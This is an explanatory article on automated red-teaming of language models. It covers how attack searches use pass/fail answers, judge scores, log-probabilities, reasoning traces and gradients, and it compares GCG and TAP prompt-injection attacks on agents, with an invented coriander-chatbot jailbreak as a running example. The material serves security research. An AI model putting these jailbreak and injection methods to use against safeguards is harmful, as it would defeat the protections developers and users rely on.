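# What feedback automated attackers should see when they test AI systems

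## How an automated attack search works and what it can be shown

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weak points before somebody hostile does. Developers of AI systems and outside researchers do much of it by hand, trying to talk a chatbot into something it should refuse. Increasingly, programs do this instead. An automated attacker, often itself a language model, sends an input to the system under attack (the target), receives a feedback signal, and uses it to propose a better input. The signal may be only a yes or no, the target's whole answer, a score out of ten from a second model, or numbers from inside the target that customers never see.

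A search that gets more feedback should find more weaknesses, and a developer wants to know about all of them. But outsiders cannot see everything the developer can, so an attack found using inside information may be a poor guide to what an outsider would have managed.

### The loop

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-step loop behind most attacks that adapt to their target. The attacker proposes a batch of inputs, scores each one using the feedback, selects the best, and updates whatever generates the inputs to improve the next batch.

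In an invented example, a supermarket has instructed its cookery chatbot never to give a recipe with coriander. The automated attacker's goal is to get one. A judge, meaning a model that assesses the chatbot's replies for the attacker, scores each one from 0 to 10 on how close it comes to that goal.

In round one the attacker sends a flat demand, a general question about herbs, a request for a curry and a request for a shopping list. The replies score 0, 1, 4 and 2. The attacker drops the first two requests and writes four variations on the curry and the shopping list. In round two the replies score 3, 4, 6 and 2. The 6 is for a reply that recommends "a fresh green herb" without naming it. In round three the attacker builds on the request that drew that reply, and one of the four new replies is a full recipe that includes coriander, so the attack succeeds within twelve queries.

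If the same attacker gets only pass/fail feedback, it has eight identical failures after two rounds, which give it no reason to prefer the curry request to the flat demand. It may still find the winning request by chance, or guess it using the cooking knowledge in its underlying model.

Real attacks carry out these steps in different ways. In reinforcement learning, a model proposes inputs, and its weights change after each batch to make proposals like the high-scoring ones more likely. A genetic search keeps a pool of the best inputs so far and has a language model alter them, without changing the model's weights. Gradient methods calculate which change to try next. Nasr and colleagues, who recruited more than 500 human red-teamers, count human red-teaming as a fourth version of the loop, in which people do the updating mentally.

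### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants the model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in a web page, an email or a file for somebody's AI agent (a model that can act through tools, for instance by sending mail or deleting files) to read and obey. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people keep using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. Official usage does little to clear this up, because the US standards institute NIST (2025) calls the hidden-instruction kind "indirect" prompt injection and also defines a "direct" kind, in which the user's own instructions override those of the application's designer.

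*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak research, defines a successful jailbreak formally. An attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model M would normally refuse, applies a transformation T, and receives the reply R = M(T(P)). The jailbreak succeeds if Judge(R, P) = true. The judge receives the original request instead of the transformed one because the transformation may change the wording so much that the judge could no longer recognize the attacker's intent. Under this definition, success is a yes-or-no verdict, and any more detailed feedback is an aid to getting a yes.

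Jailbreaks and prompt injections differ in what the attacker can see. A jailbreaker reads every reply, but someone who plants instructions in a web page does not, because the agent replies to the victim. That attacker may receive a stolen file if the injection works, but gets no sign of how close it came if it fails. NIST accordingly lists the ability to alter material that a model will read separately from the ability to query the model. An attacker can, however, open an account with the same agent and practice there, with the same feedback any user gets.

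Success is often easier to establish for an injection. A tester can check whether the agent sent the email, which is a ground-truth check that doesn't rely on a model's judgment. It is much harder to determine whether a chatbot's answer would really help a poisoner.

### The signals, from nothing to gradients

The table lists the possible signals roughly by how much information they give, using a failed attempt on the cookery chatbot as the example. An API is the paid channel through which customers' programs query a model, and open weights are model files that anyone may download.

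| Signal | What the attacker receives after a failed attempt | Who can normally get it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Silence | Anyone, even an attacker who can only plant text for other people's agents |
| Pass/fail | "Blocked" | Any user |
| The target's text | The refusal or half-answer, in full | Any user |
| A judge's number | "4 out of 10" | Anyone who can run a second model on the target's text |
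| A judge's critique | A sentence or two on what the reply lacked | Anyone who can run a second model on the target's text |
| Log-probabilities | How likely each next word was, including words the target did not choose | API customers of some models; holders of open weights; the developer |
| Reasoning trace | The text the target wrote while working towards its refusal | Holders of open weights; the developer; outside testers if the developer agrees |
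| Gradients | An estimate, for every part of the request, of which small change would bring the recipe closer | Holders of open weights; the developer |

An attacker can develop an attack without feedback from the target. Ten of the 34 jailbreak methods in the survey by Xu and colleagues need no interaction with the target during the search. Others use a surrogate, a stand-in model that the attacker can study freely, and rely on the attack to transfer to the real target. NIST points out that open weights make this practical against closed systems.

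An attacker who sees only pass/fail feedback can do better than blind guessing, at least for images. To make a classifier mislabel a photograph, the attacker can start from a different image that already gets the wanted label and move it step by step towards the photograph, checking each time whether the label still holds. Each answer shows which side of the classifier's decision boundary the current image is on. The method relies on shrinking a distance, which is easy to measure between images but not between sentences. This is probably why it works poorly on chatbots.

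The next three rows of the table differ less than they appear to. If a judge has read only the target's text, which the attacker already has, its score or critique adds no new fact about the target. The score lets a simple search rank the replies, and the critique gives a language model advice it can act on. But if the judge also sees private material, such as the target's reasoning, its critique passes on privileged access, meaning information an outside attacker could not get, even though it looks like ordinary advice.

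The search can also get a numerical score from the defence itself. When Nasr and colleagues attacked filters that screen inputs for prompt injections, they gave the search both the filter's verdict and its confidence score. An outside attacker can see that score only if the filter can be downloaded or the vendor returns it.

Log-probabilities are the logarithms of probabilities that the target model computes as it writes. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the chatbot's refusals begin with "Sorry" and its recipes with "Here". For one request the probability of "Here" is 0.0001, and for another it is 0.01. A user sees the same refusal both times, but a search with access to the log-probabilities, about −9.2 and −4.6, can detect that the second request made "Here" a hundred times more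 likely. Xu and colleagues say attacks that use such exposed numbers are popular because the feedback is highly informative and makes the search efficient.

Outsiders can read log-probabilities from some models but not others, and access changes over time. Google introduced the feature for API customers in July 2025. It shows the probability of the chosen token and of its top alternatives, as Dong (2025) explained in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*. In a later thread on Google's developer forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a customer reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash returned no log-probabilities, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still did. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a customer on OpenAI's forum posted an error message stating that log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". These are customers' reports and give no motive.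 One possible motive is that outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and architecture that its developer would rather keep secret, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) describe in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*.

Companies guard reasoning traces more closely. *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-era guide for API customers, says they can see how many reasoning tokens the model used, and must pay for them, but can read only a summary. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss gives full access to its reasoning, according to the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text*. Outside evaluators sometimes see the reasoning of closed models, and a developer can give it to its own automated attacker.

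Gradients give an attacker more information than any other signal in the table, but that doesn't guarantee a better search. Let L(x) be a score for the request x, such as the log-probability that the reply opens with "Here". Inside the model, x is a long list of numbers. The gradient is the list of slopes ∂L/∂xᵢ, each giving the rate at which L would change if that number changed slightly. The attacker can use these slopes to choose what to try next, whereas a log-probability only scores the attempt just made. But words are discrete, and no real word is a tiny change away from "curry", so the attacker has to switch to an actual token and hope that the estimate holds over the distance. Nasr and colleagues find that gradient attacks on text are still unreliable, partly for this reason, and generally recommend methods that work on the wording directly.

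Researchers often reduce all this to three labels. Charnock and colleagues define black-box access as sending queries and reading outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. In their scheme, grey-box access adds some internal numbers, such as log-probabilities, and white-box access is full access, including gradients and the ability to retrain the model. NIST defines the labels by what the attacker knows, so someone who knows the target's architecture but not its weights is a grey-box attacker, even if the target returns only text. Nasr and colleagues use their own three access levels and count the target's output probabilities as black-box access. So when a paper reports a "black-box attack", readers can't tell from the label whether the attacker could see log-probabilities, and they have to look up what each query returned.

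### Feedback, budget, knowledge and skill

The idea of treating feedback as a separate dimension comes from earlier work on image classifiers. The survey *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023) sorted 164 attacks by what each one assumed about the attacker. It used four dimensions: whether the attacker can query the target before the final attempt, what the API returns for each query (the winning label alone, confidence scores for the top few labels, or scores for every label), and the quality and the quantity of the data the attacker starts with. Earlier surveys had grouped attacks by method, which hid the fact that many published comparisons were between a well-informed attacker and a poorly informed one.

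With a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that saw every score almost always succeeded. Suya and colleagues built a new attack for the intermediate case, where the API returns the top label and its score. It beat the only earlier attack designed for that case but mostly did worse than a label-only attack that ignored the score. The score cannot have done harm, since an attacker can always ignore it, but researchers had no good method for using it. The survey describes this case as the most likely one for deployed services. When other experiments find little benefit from more detailed feedback, the reason may also be the lack of a good method for using it.

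Three other things move success rates about as much as feedback does, and papers often change them at the same time.

The first is the budget of queries and computing time. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG, a well-known gradient attack on language models, uses roughly a quarter of a million queries to produce one short string. Few outsiders could send that many to a hosted service unnoticed. Computing time matters even when the attacker gets no feedback. One of the image attacks that Suya and colleagues re-ran never queried its target during the search, but its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when they let it run longer on the attacker's own machines. A larger query budget can also make up for less detailed feedback. If the target's answers vary from one try to the next, an attacker can turn pass/fail feedback into a number by sending the same request a hundred times and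 counting the passes.

Knowledge of the task and its surroundings is a further, separate factor. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between information about a model, access to it, and the time a tester has. MELON, one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, relies on a hidden test prompt. Their search beat it 76% of the time with no knowledge of how it worked, and 95% of the time after they gave the attacker the defence's paper and implementation. A head start had an even larger effect in the image experiments. An attack that received every score needed 2,317 queries on average, but only 117 when it began from pictures that already fooled four surrogate models. The success rate was 100% in both cases, and the feedback per query was the same.

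An attack's success also depends on the target's system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator writes, even if the attacker knows nothing about it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, prepared jailbreaks against seven small open models in their default state, then replayed them unchanged after using the system prompt to give each model a personality. Against Llama-2-7B, the success rate of an attack guided by log-probabilities rose from 2% to 58%. In another pairing, the rate fell from 54% to 2%. The attacker received no feedback during the replay, so differences in feedback did not cause these changes. Two laboratories could therefore give their attackers identical feedback and still report very different success rates because one used a system prompt that told its model to be conscientious.

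The success of an attack also depends on the skill of whoever writes the proposals. On a subset of the defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them despite having only limited information and feedback. The comparison is a little unfair to the program, since hundreds of people bring more attempts as well as more ideas. Still, a strong proposer with limited feedback can evidently beat a weaker one with better feedback, so an experiment on the value of a feedback signal has to keep the proposer fixed.

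### What makes a test realistic

People who call a test realistic, or unrealistic, may have any of four things in mind.

One part of realism is whether an outsider could have had the same signal. The last column of the table shows this for most cases. It depends on the target, since outsiders can't get gradients for a closed model but anyone can get them for an open one. An outsider without the signal couldn't discover an attack the same way, but could still use it. Once a developer's tester has used gradients to find a sentence that works, anyone who learns the sentence can type it.

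The search can also be shown whether its attack resembles what people send. A search that optimizes only its score can produce gibberish that no customer would write and that a crude filter would catch. Some methods therefore penalize text to which a language model assigns low probability. An injection that reads like an office memo is more worrying, because a filter strict enough to stop it will also stop real memos.

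Suya and colleagues point out that the provider's rate limits, prices and the wish to avoid suspicion all restrict a real attacker's queries, and they want researchers to compare attacks by the resources an attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues deliberately assume a large computing budget because they are asking whether a defence can be broken at all, and they don't consider a defence protective if a day of computing on a cluster of graphics chips would break it. Both approaches are reasonable, depending on the question. A developer who wants to know whether a safeguard is sound should follow Nasr and colleagues, while one who wants to know what will probably happen next month needs to account for attackers' limits. Even Nasr and colleagues grant that filters they broke are useful against unsophisticated attackers.

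The last part is whether the harm is real. Model judges can be manipulated, and a search that optimises a judge's score may find inputs that only fool the judge, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand. A judge could give the cookery chatbot a 10 for three warm paragraphs about coriander with no recipe in them, or a 0 for a good recipe that calls the herb cilantro.

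## What theory says about the value of a richer signal

An attacker whose attempts nearly always fail can predict each answer before it arrives, and learns almost nothing from being right. Information theory puts a number on this. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, a pass/fail answer carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information, a quantity known as entropy. It peaks at one bit when p is 50%, as with a fair coin. At a success chance of 0.1% it is about 0.011 bits, so the attacker needs nearly ninety queries to learn as much as a single query would reveal about a target that fails half the time.

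### When success is rare

This problem arises in reinforcement learning. A common method samples a group of attempts at the same task and adjusts the model towards those that did better than the rest of their group. If every attempt failed, there is nothing to adjust towards. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance that a group of N attempts contains both passes and failures as 1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ, where p is the chance that a single attempt passes. For groups of eight, that is 99% when p is 50% and 0.8% when p is 0.1%.

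Zhu and colleagues trained models to repair software and solve mathematics problems, but the same arithmetic applies to attackers. For hard tasks, they restarted the model partway through one of its own successful attempts, which moved the success rate closer to half. Together with the reverse treatment for easy tasks, this got training to its previous best level in as little as half the time. But the method for hard tasks needs at least one success in the group, and an attacker facing a well-defended target may not have one.

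Rare success also makes it hard to tell a good attack from a bad one. Suppose the attacker wants to know which of two attacks works more often, accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that isn't there (5% significance), and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power). The standard approximation for the number of trials of each attack is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

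For success rates of 1% and 2%, this is 7.85 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 trials per attack. For 25% and 50%, where the better attack also succeeds twice as often, it is about 55.

| Success rate of the weaker attack | Most a pass/fail answer can carry | Groups of eight with mixed results | Trials of each attack needed to tell it from one twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 bits | 0.8% | about 23,500 |
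| 1% | 0.08 bits | 8% | about 2,300 |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 57% | about 200 |
| 25% | 0.81 bits | 90% | about 55 |

A search can tolerate more errors than a statistician would accept, and large improvements are much easier to detect than small ones. Distinguishing an attack that succeeds 1% of the time from one that succeeds 50% of the time takes roughly nine trials of each. Pass/fail feedback is therefore a poor guide for making small improvements to an attack that rarely succeeds, but it is good enough for detecting a large improvement.

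### More bits, fewer queries?

A richer signal can carry more information. A score from 0 to 10 has eleven possible values, so it carries at most log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) proposes a law for attacks on language models based on this idea. To infer a hidden property of the target with an error probability of at most ε, an attacker would need at least log₂(1/ε) / I queries, where I is the number of bits each reply reveals about that property.

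The formula can't be a strict minimum for a yes-or-no property. If each reply revealed the property, it would carry one bit (I = 1) and a single query would be enough, but for an error of 0.1% the formula gives ten queries. The paper's version for a long hidden text, such as a system prompt, is sounder, because someone who has to pick out one text among K possibilities needs about log₂ K bits, however they get them. A jailbreaker has a different problem, because they already know what they want the target to do and have to find a request that makes it happen.

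The experiments are more useful than the bound. Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models in three ways: extracting system prompts, jailbreaking, and recovering text that the researchers had made the model unlearn. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the answer text, about a hundred when they saw logits (the raw numbers behind the token probabilities), and a few dozen when they saw the reasoning trace. Across the adaptive attacks, doubling the estimated information per query roughly halved the number of queries needed. Attacks that only paraphrased the request until something worked didn't use the logits, so they gained nothing from them.

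The number of bits in a signal is also a poor guide to how useful each bit is. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) includes a short proof that choosing one of N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits, or three bits when N is eight. If one of eight prepared attacks always works and the others never do, three bits are enough to identify it, which raises the success rate from 12.5% for a random pick to 100%. A chatbot's long refusal may contain hundreds of bits, but nearly all of them are about its choice of words.

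### Selection needs differences

A search that keeps its best attempts and alters them resembles natural selection, and an identity from evolutionary biology, George Price's equation, describes both. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, derives it in this form:

Δθ̄ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ)

Here θ is any measurable trait of a population's members, and θ̄ is its average. The relative fitness w is the number of copies a member leaves in the next round, scaled so that the average is 1. The covariance measures how strongly members with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The last term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, weighted by w.

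Suppose the four requests that opened the attack on the cookery chatbot have true chances of 0%, 1%, 4% and 2% of getting the coriander recipe, an average of 1.75%. An attacker that tries each once and sees only pass or fail has a 93% chance of seeing four failures. It then has no reason to favour any request, so every w is 1 and the covariance is zero. If a judge instead ranks the replies correctly, and the attacker drops the two worst requests and makes two copies of each of the others, the values of w are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The covariance is then 1.25 percentage points, and the average success chance rises to 3% before the attacker rewrites any requests.

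When every request fails, only the last term is left. If the rewriting is random, the population drifts and probably gets worse, because most random edits to a carefully worded request will damage it. A language model that rewrites requests intelligently may improve them on average without any feedback, by drawing on its training.

The equation is true of any population by definition, and can't predict whether a particular search will work. But it separates what the feedback contributes from what the proposer contributes. Frank also shows that the covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by a slope, which is how steeply fitness rises with the trait. A search therefore needs both varied candidates and a score that distinguishes them. As the population shrinks towards a single point, the slope becomes the gradient.

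### What a gradient adds, and why text spoils it

Selection has to estimate the slope from many scored attempts, while a gradient calculation gets it from one. The difference in queries grows with the size of the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. An attacker who sees only scores and wants the slope for each number separately has to change them one at a time, which takes 150,528 extra queries. An attacker who has the weights gets every slope from one backward pass through the network.

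A slope reliably predicts how a score will change only for small steps. For example, the score L(x) = x − x² has a slope of 1 at x = 0. Based on that slope, a step of 0.1 should raise the score by 0.1, and it actually raises it by 0.09. A step of 1 should raise the score by 1 but leaves it unchanged, and a step of 2 lowers it. Someone attacking an image can take small steps and recalculate the slope after each one, but someone attacking text can't, because swapping one token for another is a step of whatever size the vocabulary allows. Gradient attacks on text therefore tend to use the slopes to shortlist replacements and then test them, which requires much of the computation that the gradient was meant to save.

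The other difficulty is that a gradient needs a score the attacker can calculate from the model's numbers, and nobody has a formula for harm. The usual substitute is the probability that the reply opens with a compliant phrase. Rando, Zhang and colleagues call this a "toy" objective in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, and argue that safety depends too much on context and judgment to be written as a loss function, the kind of formula that gradient methods optimize. For image classifiers, by contrast, the goal was a wrong label, and automated attacks beat people at finding the worst cases.

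Selecting requests by a stand-in can raise true success up to a point, but selecting more strictly can then lower it. Suppose four requests make the cookery chatbot open with "Here" 1%, 5%, 20% and 60% of the time, but get the recipe 0%, 2%, 4% and 0% of the time. The last one mostly gets the reply "Here is why I can't discuss coriander." If the attacker keeps the two requests with the highest rates of "Here", the average chance of a recipe rises from 1.5% to 2%. If it keeps only the top one, the chance falls to zero. In Price's terms, the attacker sets w by the stand-in, and average true success improves only to the extent that w and true success rise together among the current candidates. A judge's score is also a stand-in and has its own errors.

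Pass/fail feedback can have the advantage here. When it comes from a ground-truth check, it measures the goal itself, so there is no gap between signal and goal to exploit. A filter's "not blocked" is a weaker signal, because a harmless request would get the same result.

### Warnings from image classifiers

Research on images had already shown that a failed gradient attack is poor evidence of safety. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the model. Seven depended on making the gradients useless. Some inserted an operation with no meaningful gradient, some added randomness that changed the gradient with each calculation, and some chained together so many computations that the gradients became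 too small or too large to use.

Images that fooled the models still existed. Where gradients were missing, Athalye and colleagues ran the real defence to get the output but used a smooth approximation of it to calculate the gradient. They averaged over the randomness in randomised defences, and when gradients vanished, they rewrote the problem in different variables. These methods defeated six of the seven defences that relied on spoiled gradients completely and the other partly. Of the two defences that hadn't relied on them, the better one trained the model on attacked images and still classified 47% of such images correctly.

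They also listed five symptoms of the problem. One is that a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, which shouldn't happen because an attacker with full access can always ignore the gradients. Another is that random sampling succeeds where gradient attacks failed, which is a good reason to test gradient attacks on language models against random proposals. The absence of these symptoms proves less than their presence. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case.

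*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, which uses neither gradients nor scores. It starts from a mislabelled image and moves step by step towards the original photograph. At each step the program tries a small random sideways move. It shortens these moves if far fewer than half of them keep the label wrong, and lengthens them if half or more do. This keeps the success rate near 50%, where a yes-or-no answer carries the most information.

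On ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million predictions per image, far more than two attacks that use gradients. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 predictions and as many gradient calculations, and DeepFool, a simpler method, needed 7 predictions and 37 gradient calculations. The Boundary Attack's final changes to the image were smaller than Carlini–Wagner's and somewhat larger than DeepFool's. The 1.2 million predictions were for running the attack until it could improve no further, and its changes became almost invisible much earlier.

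*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) gets more information out of each answer. The attack finds a point on the boundary by binary search, tries a batch of small random moves from there, and averages their directions, counting successes as +1 and failures as −1. The average points roughly along the gradient, so the attacker can estimate the gradient from yes-or-no answers alone. In one test on small images, the attack achieved with 1,000 queries what had taken the Boundary Attack 20,000. On larger images, it matched the precision of gradient attacks after 10,000 to 15,000 queries, but it could produce any wrong label, while the gradient attacks had to produce a particular one. When it also had to produce a particular label, 25,000 queries were not enough to match them.

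These counts show how much more a better algorithm can get from the same signal. At the 1,800 requests a minute that Google's image service then allowed, 1.2 million queries take eleven hours and 15,000 take about eight minutes. The counts are now dated, and later methods such as *ADBA* (2024) aim to use even fewer queries.

Decision-only attacks also exposed defences that had only hidden their gradients. Defensive distillation, a training method, had cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%, but Chen and colleagues' decision-only attack succeeded against it 86% of the time with 1,000 queries and 99% with 50,000. A model trained on attacked images resisted both kinds of attack. The decision-only attack succeeded 11% of the time with 50,000 queries, and a gradient attack succeeded 7.4% of the time.

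These methods are hard to carry over to language models, partly because there is no distance to shrink. They also start from a successful attack, and a jailbreaker with a 0.1% success rate may not have one.

### What the formulas leave out

Which signal helps most against a real model depends on the success rate the attacker starts with, and we can't get that rate from theory. If a capable language model's first proposals already work 30% of the time, a pass/fail answer carries 0.88 bits of information and a judge may add little. If they work one time in ten thousand, the same judge could let the attacker search for a successful attack instead of guessing repeatedly. We should therefore expect richer feedback to matter more as defences improve, provided that the score still distinguishes one failure from another, which it can't do if the target refuses everything in the same words.

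Theory also doesn't show whether the attacks found will be realistic. The formulas have no term for what an outsider could have seen, or for whether a customer would write such text. Price's equation does suggest why a search can produce gibberish. If the score ignores a quality such as readability, selection changes that quality only through its covariance with the score.

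## Experiments that compare gradients, random search and a judge's feedback

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares two well-known methods, GCG and TAP, on the same 80 tasks. GCG follows gradients, which requires the target's weights, while TAP uses a judge's scores and needs only the target's visible behavior. TAP succeeded about twice as often. However, the methods differ in more than their feedback, and the paper's side experiments show that the other differences matter a great deal, so the result doesn't establish that a developer gains little by giving an automated attacker gradients.

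### How GCG and TAP search

Both attacks in this comparison are prompt injections. Suppose a user asks an agent to look up a calendar entry. The attacker can edit the entry and wants the agent to email a stranger.

GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) is a method that Andy Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 for jailbreaks. In the version for agents, the attacker writes the instruction plainly, surrounds it with filler tokens, and lets the program change only the filler. The attacker also picks a sentence y with which a hijacked agent would probably begin its reply, such as one agreeing to send the email. The program then tries to minimise a loss:

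L(x) = −Σⱼ log P(yⱼ | x, y₁ … yⱼ₋₁)

Here x is everything the agent has read, including the filler, and yⱼ is the j-th token of the sentence. If the sentence has three tokens, with probabilities of 10%, 50% and 50%, the loss is about 3.7. Changing the filler so that the first probability rises to 40% lowers the loss to about 2.3.

Hofer and colleagues adapted code from *May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025), which divides each round of GCG into a guiding step and a greedy step. In the guiding step, the program uses the gradient to estimate how the loss would change if it swapped any filler token for any other token in the vocabulary. With 30 filler tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, there are 4.5 million possible swaps, so the program draws a few hundred from those with the best estimates. In the greedy step, it runs the model on each of these, measures the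 actual loss and keeps the best, so the gradient affects only which swaps get tested.

In TAP (tree of attacks with pruning), an attacker model writes several injections, the agent reads each one, and a judge model rates the agent's first response from 1 to 10 for progress towards the attacker's goal. The program discards the injections with low scores, and the attacker writes variations on the rest. For each earlier attempt, the attacker sees the score, the agent's full reply, any tools the agent called, and standard advice that depends on the score.

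In Hofer and colleagues' setup, one GCG search could test about 205,000 versions of the filler, while one TAP search could try roughly a hundred injections. AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an agent's working environment, ran the ground-truth check only after the searches, so neither could use the result.

### The main results

The 80 tasks came from four AgentDojo settings: office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack. In each setting, Hofer and colleagues paired each of five ordinary user tasks with each of four attacker goals. For each method, they ran four searches per pair and tested each resulting injection six times, for a total of 1,920 trials.

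They also tried a "universal" version of each attack, in which the program searched for one piece of text that works with any attacker goal. It used 18 training pairs and didn't know which task the victim would give the agent. In the single-task version, the attacker knew the user's exact request and the contents of the agent's environment, which few real attackers would know.

| Attack | Model writing the injections | Success on Qwen3-4B | Success on GPT-5 |
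|---|---|---|---|
| GCG, single-task | None | 23.0% | Under 1%, transferred |
| GCG, universal | None | 24.1% | Under 1%, transferred |
| TAP, single-task | GPT-5 | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | GPT-5 | 45.2% | 4.7% |
| TAP, single-task | GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 2.8% |
| TAP, universal | GPT-5-mini | 10.7% | 0.4% |

Stating the attacker's goal as an instruction, without any search, worked on Qwen3-4B about 25% of the time in the Slack setting, 20% in banking and almost never in the other two. The average was roughly 11%. GCG doubled that rate and TAP with GPT-5 quadrupled it, but in the office setting universal GCG did as well as TAP or better.

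The GPT-5 results don't support any conclusion about gradients, because only TAP attacked GPT-5 directly and saw its responses. GCG needs weights that OpenAI doesn't release, so Hofer and colleagues replayed injections that GCG had found on open models. The gap between 4.5% and under 1% therefore reflects the advantage of getting any feedback from the real target, as well as any difference between the methods. Even a 4.7% success rate can be a serious problem if the attacker keeps trying. Universal TAP succeeded at least once in four attempts on 30% of the task pairs, and single-task TAP on about 14%, although their average success rates were nearly equal.

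The direct comparison of a judge's feedback with gradients rests on one target, Qwen3-4B, a small open model with four billion parameters. The researchers also ran GCG on Gemma3-4B, but couldn't run TAP on it because they found no compatible way to serve the model with tools.

TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours for a single-task search, against 1.5 hours for GCG on an Nvidia H200 chip. The gap was wider for universal attacks, at 2.4 and 21.9 hours, because GCG had to work through all 18 training pairs during the search. These figures are elapsed times and exclude the computing that OpenAI's machines did to run TAP's attacker and judge. Hofer and colleagues attribute GCG's poor results to unstable optimisation under a reasonable computing budget. They tested each method with only one budget, so we don't know whether GCG would have caught up with a larger one.

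### Better feedback or a better writer?

TAP had an advantage unrelated to feedback. GPT-5, a frontier model at the time, wrote TAP's injections, and its instructions listed known persuasion strategies. GCG started from meaningless filler.

Hofer and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as the writer and kept the judge, the scoring and the number of attempts the same. Single-task TAP lost eight percentage points on Qwen3-4B but stayed well ahead of GCG. Universal TAP fell from 45.2% to 10.7%, less than half the rate of universal GCG. Someone who had run only the universal comparison with GPT-5-mini would have concluded that gradients work better than a judge's feedback.

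The reversal is somewhat uncertain. Each universal figure is an average over only four attacks, one from each search, so a single lucky search could change it a lot. Some of the drop may also come from refusals rather than a lack of skill. GPT-5-mini sometimes declined to write an injection, or wrote one that warned the target not to trust it. Adjusting the setup reduced refusals and blanks from 47% of outcomes to about 23%. GPT-5 refused less often.

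It is also unclear how much GPT-5 used the feedback when it was the attacker. On Qwen3-4B, a generic injection often worked at the first attempt, after the search had tried only one or two candidates. The judge's scores can't have improved those injections, because the attacker hadn't seen any scores. The judge was also right only about half the time on this target. A missing experiment would have GPT-5 write the same number of injections without seeing any scores or replies. This would probably work nearly as well as full TAP against Qwen3-4B, but the feedback probably matters more when GPT-5 is the target, where first attempts rarely work.

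Earlier jailbreak results ranked the two methods the other way around. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, collected figures from older papers in which GCG beat TAP on all five open models, by 43.9% to 7.3% on Llama 2. Those tests predate GPT-5, so TAP had weaker models writing its prompts. They also measured how often a model produced forbidden text, which is a different problem from redirecting an agent.

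Success rates can differ as much between two gradient-free methods as between TAP and GCG. *AutoDojo* (2026) introduces a search in which a language model writes and improves injections. The search succeeded 52.4% of the time against undefended agents, while the best of four earlier black-box attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time with the same number of runs on the target. A 20-point gap between a gradient method and a judge-guided one therefore doesn't prove that the difference in feedback caused it.

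### GCG without the gradient

A cleaner test is to remove only the gradient from GCG. Pandya and colleagues did this by filling the shortlist with random swaps, then measuring the loss of each and keeping the best, as GCG normally does. They attacked defences that train a model to ignore instructions hidden in data. On average, the loss fell almost exactly as fast with random swaps as with swaps chosen using the gradient.

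Hofer and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-4B in the Slack and office settings. Random swaps succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided swaps about 25%. At least one of four attempts worked on 67% of task pairs with random swaps and on 50% with gradient-guided swaps. The gradient didn't visibly help, but there were only 40 pairs across the two settings, so the gap is about seven pairs and could easily be luck.

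The random version still got a lot of feedback, because it measured the loss of every candidate. That requires the target's probabilities for a sentence the target hasn't written. The search depends on that measurement. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) includes a control that adds one random string to each harmful request without searching, and it did much worse than GCG. In the same experiments, replacing exact gradients with predictions that took less compute left GCG's success rate about the same. So GCG seems to get most of its power from measuring candidates, and approximate gradients seem to be good enough for choosing which candidates to measure.

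Nurlanov and colleagues built a jailbreak method, RAILS, on the same idea. It makes random swaps in a string of filler text, measures the loss and continues from the best string. With about 250,000 evaluations each on Llama-2-7B, the basic version of RAILS succeeded 42% of the time (±4 points) and GCG 45% (±5 points).

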